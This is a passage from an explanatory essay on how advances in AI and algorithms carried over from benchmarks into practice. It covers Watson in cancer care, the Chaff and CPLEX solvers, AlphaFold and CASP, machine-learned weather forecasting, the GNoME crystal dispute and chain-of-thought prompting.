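IBM soon presented Watson as a tool for medicine, especially for cancer. *Jeopardy!* was poor preparation for that work. About 95% of its answers are titles of Wikipedia articles, so the correct answer is almost always a short name that already appears in a text. But a doctor choosing a treatment has to weigh a patient's history, incomplete records and evidence that experts may interpret differently, and often no document contains the answer.

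The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas began working with IBM in 2012 on software to advise on leukaemia. University auditors later found that the project had cost more than $62 million and that doctors were not using the software to treat patients. It also did not work with the hospital's new records system. The auditors examined contracts and spending, and expressly gave no opinion on the software's quality.

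A second product, Watson for Oncology, did reach hospitals in several countries. Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained it to recommend treatments. In 2018 reporters at STAT, a medical news site, revealed internal IBM documents that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations and training on a small number of invented patients. For one hypothetical patient with severe bleeding, the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding.

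Published studies mostly measured how often the system agreed with local doctors. At a hospital in India, its suggestions for 638 breast cancer patients matched the doctors' choices in 93% of cases. In a South Korean study of colon cancer, its first-choice recommendations matched in just under half. The system could often reproduce standard practice, but hospitals buy such systems to improve on their doctors' decisions, and agreement rates don't measure whether patients did any better.

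Watson's reputation was the main thing that carried over from *Jeopardy!* to health care. It brought IBM customers and partners within about a year, long before anyone had evidence that the system helped patients. IBM spent billions of dollars buying health-data companies, and in 2022 it agreed to sell most of the business to an investment firm, which renamed it Merative. A year later IBM launched watsonx, a set of tools for building applications with large language models. It kept the Watson name but used a different technology.

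## Solvers for logic and optimisation problems

A solver is a program that handles a class of mathematical problems. The user writes a problem in a standard form, and the solver returns an answer or a proof that none exists. A SAT (short for satisfiability) solver looks for true and false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions. A mixed-integer solver finds the best plan when some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline sends. Mixed-integer solvers improved abruptly in 1998 with version 6.5 of the commercial package CPLEX, and SAT solvers did so in 2001 with a program called Chaff. Few people outside the field noticed, but these gains reached practical users much more directly than Watson's did.

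### Chaff

Each condition in a SAT problem is a clause, such as "A or B or not C", which holds if at least one of its parts is true. Engineers can check a chip design by writing clauses that describe the circuit and adding a condition that holds only if the output is wrong. Any solution then gives inputs that trigger a bug. If no solution exists, the design meets its specification.

Solvers like Chaff try a value for one variable, work out the consequences, and backtrack when they reach a contradiction. Most of these consequences come from the rule that if every part of a clause but one is false, the remaining part must be true. Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues reported in *Chaff* (2001) that applying this rule usually took more than 90% of a solver's running time, so they set out to make it faster.

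The obvious method counts the false parts of every clause and updates the count whenever a variable changes. Chaff instead watches only two parts of each clause that are not false, such as A and B in "A or B or C or D". As long as neither becomes false, the rule cannot apply and the solver can ignore the clause.

1. The solver sets D to false. Chaff isn't watching D, so it skips the clause.
2. The solver sets A to false. Chaff visits the clause, finds that C is still open, and watches C instead of A.
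3. The solver sets B to false. Chaff visits the clause again, finds nothing else to watch, and concludes that C must be true.
4. A contradiction elsewhere makes the solver undo all of this. Chaff leaves the clause alone, because B and C are both open again.

Counting would have taken three updates as the variables were assigned and three more when the solver backtracked, while Chaff visits the clause twice. The difference grows with clause length, and it matters because fetching clauses from memory is what slows most solvers down.

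Chaff also has a rule for choosing the next variable that takes little computation. When Chaff reaches a contradiction, it works out which combination of values caused it and adds a clause that rules the combination out, as GRASP, a solver from 1996, also does. Every variable has one counter for true and one for false, and a counter goes up when a new clause contains the variable in that form. If the last two contradictions produced the clauses "A or not B" and "A or C", then "A is true" has two points, while "B is false" and "C is true" have one each, so Chaff tries A as true next. From time to time it divides all the counters by a constant, which favours variables from recent contradictions. A popular earlier rule depended on which clauses were still unsatisfied at each guess. Chaff updates its counters only when it adds a clause, and choosing variables takes about 10% of its time on some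 hard problems.

The hardest tests used formulas from microprocessor verification. Moskewicz and colleagues compared Chaff with GRASP and another leading solver, SATO, with a limit of 100 or 1,000 seconds per formula.

| Set | Formulas | GRASP failed on | SATO failed on | Chaff's time to solve all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS 1.0 | 48 | 5 | 5 | 48 seconds |
| SSS 1.0a | 8 | 6 | 6 | 20 seconds |
| SSS-SAT 1.0 | 100 | not competitive | 32 of 41 tried | 457 seconds |
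| FVP-UNSAT 1.0 | 4 | 2 of 3 tried | 2 of 3 tried | 735 seconds |
| VLIW-SAT 1.0 | 100 | 19 of 20 tried | 19 of 20 tried | 3,143 seconds |

The paper reports a speedup of 10 to 100 times on difficult problems. This can be roughly converted into years using a timeline that Malik, who co-developed Chaff, gives in *The Quest for Efficient Boolean Satisfiability Solvers*. The timeline puts the size of problem that solvers could handle at about 100 variables in 1986, 1,000 in 1996 and 10,000 with Chaff in 2001. The first tenfold increase took ten years and the second took five, so Chaff was about five years ahead of trend. These are round numbers, though, and two problems with the same number of variables can differ enormously in difficulty.

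Chaff's lead also depended on the problems. On an older public collection, it was mostly comparable to its rivals, and on one group of formulas SATO took 1.3 seconds and Chaff took 6.2. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran old and new solvers on a computer from 1999 and one from 2019, using 200 formulas drawn from competitions around 2010. On the newer computer, GRASP solved 76 and the 2001 version of Chaff solved 71. On the older one, GRASP solved 73 and Chaff solved 48. Solvers from 2016 to 2019 solved about 190 on the newer computer. The 2001 speedup was real for microprocessor formulas, but it was not a tenfold gain on SAT problems in general.

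### CPLEX 6.5

A mixed-integer solver starts by ignoring the requirement that certain variables be whole numbers, which leaves a much easier problem called a linear program. If any of those variables come out as fractions, the solver splits the problem in two, for example into one branch where x is at most 0 and another where x is at least 1, and solves each branch the same way. It drops any branch that cannot beat the best whole-number solution found so far.

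This can fail on tiny problems. Suppose we want to maximise x + y, where x and y are whole numbers, possibly negative, and 2x + 2y is at most 1. Without the whole-number requirement, the maximum is 0.5. Splitting never finishes, because one variable can always rise while the other falls, so some branch still allows a total of 0.5. But x + y must be a whole number, and it can't exceed 0.5, so it is at most 0. Adding the condition x + y ≤ 0 solves the problem at once. A condition that removes fractional answers but no whole-number ones is called a cutting plane. Bixby (2015), in *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, uses a version of this example to explain why a customer's model with only 51 variables made no progress in 1.4 days and 32 million branches.

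Ralph Gomory published a method based on cutting planes in the 1950s. Researchers showed in 1983 and 1987 that adding such techniques to commercial solvers solved real problems that had looked intractable, yet the companies left their basic methods largely as they had been in the 1970s. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) describes thirty years of published ideas, almost none of which had been incorporated into commercial software. The developers of CPLEX 6.5 set out to include as many of them as they could.

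Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind CPLEX and its later rival Gurobi, measured the result in 2007. He ran twelve versions of CPLEX on identical computers, using 1,892 models collected from companies and universities over almost twenty years. For each pair of consecutive versions, he compared solution times on every model that at least one of the two could solve within 30,000 seconds, and took the geometric mean of the ratios. Version 6.5 was more than ten times faster than 6.0. The next largest speedup, in 1994, was 5.5-fold.

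The twelve versions gained a combined factor of about 29,500 between 1991 and 2007. Leaving out the tenfold step, speed doubled about every 17 months. A tenfold gain is 3.3 doublings, which would take 4.6 years at that rate. Subtracting the time between the two releases leaves a jump of roughly four years. The jump also looks like a one-off, since Bixby's figures for Gurobi from 2009 to 2015 imply a doubling about every 14 months, a little faster than before but much slower than in 1998.

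*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) presents the same record as a steady trend, with speed doubling every 13 months for 21 years, and attributes part of the smoothness to averaging over many problems. Both descriptions are fair, because a four-year jump looks modest on a chart of two decades but changed what the software could do for a customer who upgraded that year. Bixby believes that leading researchers asked shortly beforehand would have denied that a solver with default settings could handle a large share of real models.

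### Whether these were single changes

The capability jump in CPLEX 6.5 is one of the few whose components have been tested by removing them one at a time. *1000X MIP Tricks* (Bixby, 2012) reports the results for 78 models that earlier versions could not solve and version 6.5 solved in under 1,000 seconds.

| Group of features | Contribution to speed |
|---|---|
| Cutting planes | 33.3 times |
| Presolve (simplifying the model before the search) | 7.7 times |
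| Choosing which variable to split on | 2.7 times |
| Node presolve (simplifying again during the search) | 1.3 times |
| Heuristics (quick attempts at a good plan) | 1.1 times |
| Dive probing (testing values while following one branch down) | 1.1 times |

Cutting planes clearly mattered most, but that row combines several techniques, since Bixby lists nine families of cutting planes in the solvers of that generation. Each test left the other features in place, so the figures do not show what cutting planes would have achieved alone. The figures are also much larger than the tenfold average because they describe models selected for having benefited.

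CPLEX 6.5 came from a single decision to implement a backlog of techniques from the research literature. *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) credits the jump to cutting planes "together with various supporting features", and the evidence doesn't support a much more specific explanation. Someone reading the literature in 1997 could have seen that a large improvement was available, even without knowing when a company would combine the techniques in one product.

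Chaff comes closer to a single change, but it still had two main parts. Moskewicz and colleagues found that their rule for choosing variables improved performance on the hardest problems about tenfold, and that more efficient bookkeeping added further gains. Chaff's method of learning from contradictions came largely from GRASP. Fichte and colleagues also tested solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth had written in a uniform style to represent different periods. On the 2019 computer, his version of the older search method solved four of the 200 formulas, and his version with clause learning and related techniques solved 98. That difference is much larger than any in the comparison of GRASP with Chaff, and it reflects the whole package of techniques that several groups assembled over about five years.

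Later progress has also been hard to attribute to one idea. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) estimates that leading mixed-integer solvers have become three to six orders of magnitude faster since the early 2000s through hardware and algorithms combined, and finds that "no single technique explains the gains".

### How the gains reached users

Chaff's hardest test formulas came from microprocessor verification, so better results on them meant that engineers could check designs that had previously exceeded the time limit. Chaff's code was public, and software tools soon used SAT solvers too. Ganesh (2011) describes the solvers as the engine behind tools that test, analyse and even write programs. His chart shows the number of constraints solvers could handle rising from about 1,000 in 1998 to a million in 2010, and Chaff's successors contributed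 as much to that rise as Chaff did.

Bixby says airlines and supply chain businesses showed in the 1990s that optimisation with mixed-integer solvers could work on difficult real problems. Gurobi's new customers in 2012 came from 36 fields, including railways, forestry, steel and online dating. Some of this growth would have happened without version 6.5. *Progress in Linear Programming-Based Algorithms for Integer Programming*, published in 2000, reports that use had already risen dramatically over the previous decade, as problems with thousands of whole-number variables became solvable on a personal computer.

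One of Bixby's cases gives an idea of how much the extra speed helped in practice. A company wanted a weekly schedule for production, trucks and deliveries to wholesalers. The full model was too hard to solve, so the modellers fixed part of the schedule in advance, roughly as the human planners did, and optimised the rest. CPLEX 5.0 took 3,466 seconds on this reduced problem in 1997, and CPLEX 11 took 0.63 seconds in 2007, making it about 5,500 times faster. By then solvers could handle the full model in 100 seconds, and the resulting plan was 20% better, which is a large saving for a business but far smaller than the gain in speed.

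Carry-over was high for two main reasons. First, the benchmarks consisted largely of problems that users had already written down and wanted solved, so the tests closely resembled the work, whereas *Jeopardy!* clues had no such connection to cancer treatment. Second, solvers run inside other software. Since its first versions, CPLEX had been a library that other programs could call, and SAT solvers had shared a standard input format since 1993. A planner could install a new version and get faster answers the same day, without retraining staff or redesigning the product.

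The same arrangement limits the practical benefit of faster solvers. Someone still has to turn a business problem into variables and conditions, and a company that lacks the data or has never done this gains nothing from a faster solver.

### Uneven gains

Grace gives the most detailed data on how unevenly solvers improve. She compared the best times on 189 industrial and handcrafted SAT problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. Solving a problem took 35% less time on average after two years, but the reductions for individual problems were spread almost evenly from zero to nearly 100%. A few problems took two to ten times longer. Times improved by 24% a year for problems that initially took over 100 seconds, and by 9% for those that took under one second.

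Progress looks much more dramatic in collections that people assembled afterwards to illustrate it. In one of these, GRASP fails to solve a formula in 1,800 seconds, while Chaff solves it in 17. Two later solvers need 111 and 45 seconds, so progress was not steady even there. No solver up to 2008 could solve two other formulas in that collection. Grace warns that such examples overstate the usual rate of progress, and that mixed-integer programming attracted attention partly because it had improved so fast.

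Solvers made little progress on some families of problems. Moskewicz and colleagues left out large random formulas and a set of parity puzzles called par32 because none of the solvers did well on them. Almost two decades later, Fichte and colleagues found that the modern solver Glucose still could not solve the par32 formulas within 15 minutes, though it solved nearly everything else in that collection within a second.

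Gains in mixed-integer solvers are also uneven in ways that averages don't show. One of Bixby's techniques stops the solver from searching the same plans twice. It affected 35 of 510 test models and cut the solving time for one from over 10,000 seconds to 0.01, but the median gain among those 35 was about 1%. In 2015 Gurobi could solve 75% of a library of 3,550 models to a proven optimum within 30,000 seconds. For another 14% it found a plan provably within 10% of the best possible, and for 107 models it found no plan.

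About half of those 107 failures came from the supposedly easy first step, the linear program. Bixby reported in 2012 that the standard methods for linear programs had essentially not improved since 2004, after a 3,300-fold gain over the previous sixteen years. Progress has since resumed on graphics processors. *GPU-Accelerated Algorithm Hedging for Linear and Quadratic Programming* (2026) reports a new solver that is 2.1 times faster than one of Gurobi's main methods at high accuracy on 992 linear programs taken from mixed-integer models. On the 24 largest, the new solver is slower than one of its rivals.

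## AlphaFold and other scientific tools

Solvers reached users quickly partly because they were tested on problems users already wanted solved. Biologists have had a similar test since 1994, a contest to predict the shapes of proteins. In the 2020 contest, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 came close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments, and its lead developers won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Predicted structures have been freely available since 2021, so economists have been able to study how much the improvement has carried over to laboratory work and early drug research.

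### The protein structure problem and CASP

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. The order of the amino acids is cheap to find because DNA encodes it, but finding the shape is expensive. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) reports that determining one structure experimentally can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more. Researchers have published about 130,000 unique structures since the 1970s, covering less than 0.1% of known proteins.

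A protein has too many possible shapes for a computer to try them all. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47, so testing 10^13 a second would take about 10^34 seconds, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. The methods that work best use clues from evolution. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often survives only when the other changes to match. Comparing related proteins from many species therefore reveals pairs that change together, and these pairs are probably close to each other.

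The contest, CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), takes place every two years. The organisers collect structures that experimenters have solved, or are about to solve, but have not made public. They send teams only the amino acid sequences, and the teams usually have three weeks to return their predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental results. Nobody can tune a program to the answers, which makes CASP a better test than most AI benchmarks.

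The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. As *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* explains, the assessors lay the predicted structure over the real one and count how many amino acids are close to their true positions:

GDT = (P1 + P2 + P4 + P8) ÷ 4

P1 is the percentage of amino acids within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre), P2 the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with 50% of its amino acids within one ångström, 75% within two, 90% within four and 97% within eight scores 78. According to Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2019), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, a random model scores 20 to 30, a score above about 50 usually means the overall shape is right, and above about 75 many atomic details are right too. CASP's organisers consider a score of about 90 competitive with experiment. A score of 100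 is practically impossible because experiments also have errors.

### How large the jump was

The best median score over all targets rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002, then stayed there for years, according to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*. Scores were much lower on the hardest targets, which resemble no known structure. Hill and Stein report that winners rarely averaged more than 40 up to 2016, but that the first AlphaFold averaged nearly 60 in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 nearly 90 in 2020. They describe the AlphaFold figures as averages over all targets, but the series fits the hardest category better, because the overall median had already been near 60 for years. DeepMind's *AlphaFold* (2020) gives 2020 medians of 92.4 overall and 87.0 in the hardest category.

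| Contest | Best score, hardest targets | Best score, all targets |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | | 47 |
| 2002 | | about 60 |
| 2016 | about 40 | about 60 |
| 2018 (AlphaFold) | nearly 60 | |
| 2020 (AlphaFold 2) | 87 | 92 |

Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed in the 2018 CASP contest, estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the first AlphaFold made about 1.8 times the average gain per contest between 2012 and 2016. One contest's worth of progress was expected anyway, so the jump was 0.8 of a two-year interval, or 1.6 years of progress at the previous rate.

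If 20 points were 1.8 contests' worth of progress, one contest's worth was about 11 points. AlphaFold 2 added another 27 points on the hardest targets in two years. At the same rate, that gain would have taken roughly 4.9 years, so AlphaFold 2 was a jump of roughly 2.9 years. Together, the two AlphaFolds were about four and a half years ahead of trend.

That seems small for a result that shocked the field, and the choice of trend explains much of it. Progress was unusually fast from 2012 to 2016, after about a decade with almost none on the hardest targets. If the trend instead uses overall scores from 1994 to 2016, the old rate falls to 0.6 points a year. At that rate, the gain from 60 to 92 would have taken 55 years instead of four, a jump of about 51 years. If the trend starts in 2002, the old rate is zero and the jump has no finite size. AlQuraishi advised taking his trend with "a mountainful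 of salt". GDT also compresses gains near the top of the scale.

A well-informed person's expectations may be a better guide here than any of these lines. In 2018 AlQuraishi expected programs to get the overall shapes right by about 2022, but not to score above 90 on most targets until the late 2020s. By that standard AlphaFold 2 was seven to nine years early. He stated the second half of the forecast only afterwards, in *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (2020), so hindsight may have influenced it. Still, a lead of several years is easier to defend than one of three years or fifty.

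Progress in predicting which pairs of amino acids touch gave some warning of AlphaFold's advance. For many years, only about 20% of programs' most confident guesses were right. Kryshtafovych and colleagues report that this rose to 47% in 2016, mostly through better statistics, and to 70% in 2018, when several groups used deep neural networks. Someone who followed only the accuracy of the final predicted structures would have missed most of the 2016 advance.

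Other groups also caught up with the first AlphaFold quickly. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2021), in *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*, found that by 2020 they had passed its 2018 performance and built their methods into automatic servers, some of them public. But AlphaFold 2 had moved far ahead again. It scored above 90 on about two thirds of the 96 targets, and another group's prediction was better on only four.

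### What made AlphaFold 2 accurate

AlphaFold 2 was a complete redesign. The 2018 version predicted the distances between amino acids and left a separate procedure to find a shape that fitted them. In the new version, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe, one network goes all the way from sequences to atomic positions:

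1. A search of sequence databases finds related proteins from other organisms and lines them up with the target. The program can also use known structures of similar proteins.
2. A part called the Evoformer works on two tables, one of the aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Each of its 48 blocks updates both tables and passes information between them. Part of the update works on triangles. If A is near B and B is near C, then A can't be far from C, so two sides of a triangle constrain the third.
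3. The structure module treats every amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them into place. It may break the chain while doing so, which lets it correct one region without dragging the rest along.
4. The network feeds its output back into itself and refines it several times. It also estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

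During training, the network mainly reduces an error that compares the structure from many viewpoints:

error = average over all k and i of min(distance between x and x*, cap)

Here x is the predicted position of atom i relative to the position and orientation of amino acid k, and x* is the true position measured the same way. The cap stops a few badly misplaced atoms from dominating. Because positions are measured from every amino acid, the prediction has to get the surroundings of each one right, not just the rough overall shape.

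Jumper and colleagues ran ablations, tests that remove or change one part, and found that many different mechanisms contributed to AlphaFold's accuracy. For example, a network with either of the two forms of triangle update alone was still highly accurate, though using both worked better. Training only on experimental structures also gave high accuracy, but the developers improved it considerably by using one network to predict about 350,000 structures, then training a second network on a mixture of experimental structures and the most confident predictions.

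One test of AlphaFold shows why it is hard to divide credit for its accuracy among its parts. Removing one large sequence database lowered the average CASP score by 0.4 points, and removing a second lowered it by 0.7, but removing both lowered it by 6.1. Each database could mostly stand in for the other, so someone who tested them one at a time would have concluded that neither mattered much. Even without both, most proteins' scores hardly changed, while a few fell by more than 20 points.

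AlphaFold 2 therefore combined several changes, whereas Stockfish's adoption of a neural network was a single change. Its success didn't come from heavy spending on computers, since the main training run took about 11 days on 128 cores of Google's AI chips, a modest amount even then. It did depend on the public archive of experimental protein structures, which took half a century to build and held about 170,000 entries by 2020.

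### Accuracy on new proteins

AlphaFold 2's gain at CASP held up outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on experimental structures published after its training data ended. For 3,144 protein chains without a close relative in that data, the median error was 1.46 ångströms, about the width of a carbon atom. The median error at CASP was 0.96 ångströms, but the assessors there scored compact sections of proteins separately, which is easier than getting whole chains right. On the other hand, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* points out that CASP targets are on average more difficult than a randomly chosen new structure.

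AlphaFold's accuracy fell sharply for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences in the databases, and for chains that get their shape mostly from contact with other proteins. Its confidence estimates are useful but can be wrong. Hill and Stein cite a study in which Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with about 100 experimental structures. About 10% of the amino acids that the program had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position.

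Progress on single proteins then nearly stopped, because there was little left to gain. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025) reports a small improvement in 2022 and almost none in 2024, even though DeepMind had released AlphaFold 3 by then. For most proteins, predictions now differ from experimental structures by about as much as experimental error would produce. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* reports that at least one team got the overall fold right for every target in 2024, though individual methods still produced some poor models. The method also spread to related problems. Predictions of how several proteins fit together improved greatly in 2022, but RNA molecules, which have far fewer known structures to learn from, remain difficult.

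### Use by structural biologists

DeepMind released the code and the first 365,000 predicted structures in July 2021, eight months after the contest results. A year later the free database covered more than 200 million proteins. Many people expected it to replace much of the experimental work.

Hill and Stein examined 61,638 experimental protein structures that researchers deposited between 2017 and early 2024 and found that the rate of deposits did not fall after AlphaFold's release. More than 60% of the deposits near the end of the period used data collected after the release, so biologists weren't just finishing old projects. Leading journals also kept publishing the results at the same rate.

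After AlphaFold, researchers changed how they worked out protein structures. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, they fire X-rays at a protein crystal and reconstruct the protein's shape from the resulting pattern. This is much easier with a similar structure as a starting point, a technique called molecular replacement. Before AlphaFold, proteins without a known relative were about 40 percentage points less likely to be solved this way than proteins with one. By early 2024, the gap had shrunk to under ten points. Among molecular-replacement structures that named a starting model, more than half of those without a known relative had by then started from an AlphaFold prediction, compared with about 10% of those with one.

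Google DeepMind (2025) makes a stronger claim, that researchers who use AlphaFold 2 submit over 40% more novel experimental structures. The figure comes from the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group. Its *Impacts of AI in science* describes an analysis, supported by Google DeepMind, of 5 million publications, clinical articles, patents and protein structures. The 40% figure is compatible with Hill and Stein's flat total if AlphaFold's adopters were already more productive, and Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Yu that found this among structural biologists. Novel structures are also only part of all deposits. The total is harder to distort through selection, so it deserves more weight as a measure of the field's output.

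Other biologists benefited as well. Hill and Stein followed 546,646 proteins from 2017 to 2024, excluding papers that merely reported structures. About 8% of proteins already had an experimental structure, so a prediction told researchers little that was new about them. These served as a comparison group for the rest. The estimate is a ratio of growth rates:

effect = (growth factor for unsolved proteins ÷ growth factor for solved proteins) − 1

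For example, if papers about solved proteins grew by 10% and papers about unsolved ones by 32%, the effect would be 1.32 ÷ 1.10 − 1, or 20%. Hill and Stein's actual estimates are mostly between 16% and 25%, and reach about 40% towards the end of the period. Papers on previously unsolved proteins also became much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which supports the explanation that AlphaFold caused the increase. However, the design can't separate additional research from research shifted from other proteins.

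One such paper was about fertilisation in zebrafish. Andrea Pauli's laboratory knew that Bouncer, a protein on the egg, was essential, but not how it recognised sperm. Nobody had connected the protein Tmem81 with reproduction, but AlphaFold's structure for it led the team to propose that Tmem81 and two other sperm proteins form a complex that binds Bouncer, which they then confirmed with experiments.

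### Drug discovery

Most drugs are small molecules that attach to a protein and change what it does. Researchers identify a protein involved in a disease, test which molecules bind to it, improve the promising ones, study them in animals and then run trials in people. This usually takes 10 to 15 years, so few medicines that began with an AlphaFold structure could have been approved by now. Any effect of AlphaFold should show up sooner in early laboratory tests.

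Hill and Stein looked for such a response in ChEMBL, a public database of more than 24 million measurements of how molecules act on proteins. In the three years after AlphaFold's release, they found no shift towards proteins whose structures it had revealed. The estimate is noisy, and drug companies leave much of their testing unpublished, so a real effect could be hidden. But before AlphaFold, proteins with a known structure already had more than 60 times as much of this testing, on average, as proteins without one. Drug researchers were mostly working on proteins with known structures, where AlphaFold had little to add. Moving to an unfamiliar protein takes years of biological research to establish that it matters in a disease.

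Google DeepMind gives a more favourable account, counting more than 35,000 papers that cite AlphaFold and more than 200,000 that use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods. Research linked to AlphaFold 2 is also twice as likely as typical work in structural biology to be cited in clinical articles, according to the Innovation Growth Lab's analysis. But typical work is an easy comparison for research that uses the field's newest tool. The Innovation Growth Lab's *AI and science are colliding* also compares AlphaFold 2 with other recent advances in structural biology, and describes its effect on patents, clinical articles and disease research as "moderate and mixed".

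A predicted structure leaves out much of what a drug developer needs to know. Proteins move between shapes, and a drug may fit only one of them. At CASP in 2024, ten targets had several distinct shapes, and predictors found a previously unknown shape with high accuracy for only one target.

Predicting how tightly molecules bind is a separate problem from predicting structure. The 2024 contest asked teams to rank molecules by binding strength, and the best agreement with experiment was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. That amounts to putting about 71% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% by chance. The rankings did not improve when the organisers gave teams the true experimental structures, so even a perfect structure predictor would not have helped, at least for this task.

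Researchers also can't learn from a protein structure how the body absorbs a molecule, whether the liver breaks it down too fast, or whether it is safe in patients. They still need animal studies and clinical trials to find out. If finding a structure takes one year of a twelve-year project, getting it instantly saves at most a twelfth of the time, however accurate the prediction is.

### Weather forecasting

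Machine-learned weather forecasts moved into routine use more directly. Conventional forecasting uses a supercomputer to solve the equations of the atmosphere. The new programs are trained on decades of past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next few hours, and they repeat that step to forecast ten days ahead. In 2023 Remi Lam and colleagues at DeepMind reported that their program GraphCast was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on 90% of 1,380 measures, such as the temperature at a given height a given number of days ahead. GraphCast produced each forecast in less than a minute on a single chip.

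National weather services across Europe rely on forecasts from the ECMWF. Zied Ben Bouallègue and colleagues there tested Pangu-Weather, a similar program from the Chinese company Huawei, under near-operational conditions. It was about as accurate as the centre's conventional model, but its forecasts were too smooth and it underestimated the strength of tropical cyclones. The centre built its own system, the AIFS, and made it operational in February 2025, a little over two years after the first programs to rival its conventional forecasts appeared. In July it added a version that produces many alternative forecasts to show how uncertain the outlook is. The ECMWF reports gains of up to 20% on some measures and about a thousandfold reduction in the energy needed to produce a forecast.

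Forecasters could adopt these programs quickly because the benchmark tested nearly the same task that the programs would perform in use. The ECMWF already scored its forecasts against the weather every day, and it could send the new ones to users through existing channels. The conventional model still runs alongside the AIFS, on a finer grid, and the physics-based system still estimates the current state of the atmosphere from which both start. The physical model also does better in some rare conditions, where forecasts are among those that matter most to the public. Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that it beat several leading AI programs at forecasting record-breaking heat, cold and wind, which are by definition outside the range of the training data.

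### The GNoME dispute

In November 2023 DeepMind announced that its program GNoME had found 2.2 million new crystals, "equivalent to nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge". DeepMind seems to have converted this jump into years of past progress by comparing the 2.2 million with the 28,000 or so materials that computational searches had found in the previous decade. The result depends heavily on what counts as a find.

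GNoME looks for stable crystals, meaning ones that would not tend to break down into a lower-energy combination of other compounds. A neural network estimates the energy of a proposed crystal, a slower quantum-mechanical calculation checks the promising ones, and the results are used to train the network further. The 2.2 million crystals were stable compared with materials already in databases, but only about 380,000 were still stable when also compared with the other new crystals. At the old rate, finding that many would have taken about 136 years.

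Chemists disputed whether even these counted as discoveries. Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri, of the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined the list in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Many were small variations on known materials, and thousands contained radioactive elements too scarce for practical use. They argued that an entry should be called a material only once it has some demonstrated use. Another objection is that the calculations assume every atom has a fixed place. In real crystals, similar elements often swap places at random, so several "new" ordered crystals may correspond to one familiar disordered one.

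That objection was also central to an argument about the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. Its developers reported in a companion paper that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had made no new materials, and that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds with disordered structures. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the project, replied that it was meant to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and that people could improve on the laboratory's analysis afterwards.

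DeepMind stood by its paper. The company had presented the crystals as candidates and put the 380,000 most stable into a public database for others to test. It also pointed out that scientists elsewhere had already made 736 of the predicted structures, which is good evidence that the stability calculations can identify real crystals. But those scientists had worked independently of GNoME, so their results do not show that the predictions led anyone to a new material.

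## Step-by-step reasoning in language models

AlphaFold and the AI weather programs were new systems, but in January 2022, researchers at Google reported large gains from existing language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues. By changing only the text they typed in, the researchers doubled or tripled the largest models' scores on arithmetic word problems.

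### Chain-of-thought prompting

People usually prompted a language model with a few example questions and answers, without any working, followed by a new question. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, added the working to the examples. In one example, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three. The usual prompt would give only the answer, 11, while theirs also explains that two cans of three balls make six, and 5 + 6 = 11. After eight examples like this, a large model writes out its own steps for the new question before it answers.

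The table shows the share of problems each model solved on GSM8K, a benchmark of multi-step school word problems. Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | Parameters | Answer only | Steps first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| Codex | not stated | 19.7% | 63.1% |
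| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

Small models did slightly worse when they wrote out steps, because the steps were fluent but illogical. The gain also depended on the problem. The largest GPT-3 model's score rose from 34% to 92% on another set of multi-step problems, but fell from 91% to 89% on single-step problems and from 80% to 74% on a commonsense quiz.

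To find out why the steps help, Wei and colleagues tried three variations on LaMDA. When the model wrote only an equation before its answer, it solved 5.4% of the GSM8K problems. When it wrote a row of dots as long as the equation, which gave it extra computation without any content, it solved 6.4%. When it wrote the steps after the answer, it solved 6.1%. None of these beat the 6.5% it solved without steps. The model had to write out the worked steps before it answered. A language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so later steps can use earlier results.

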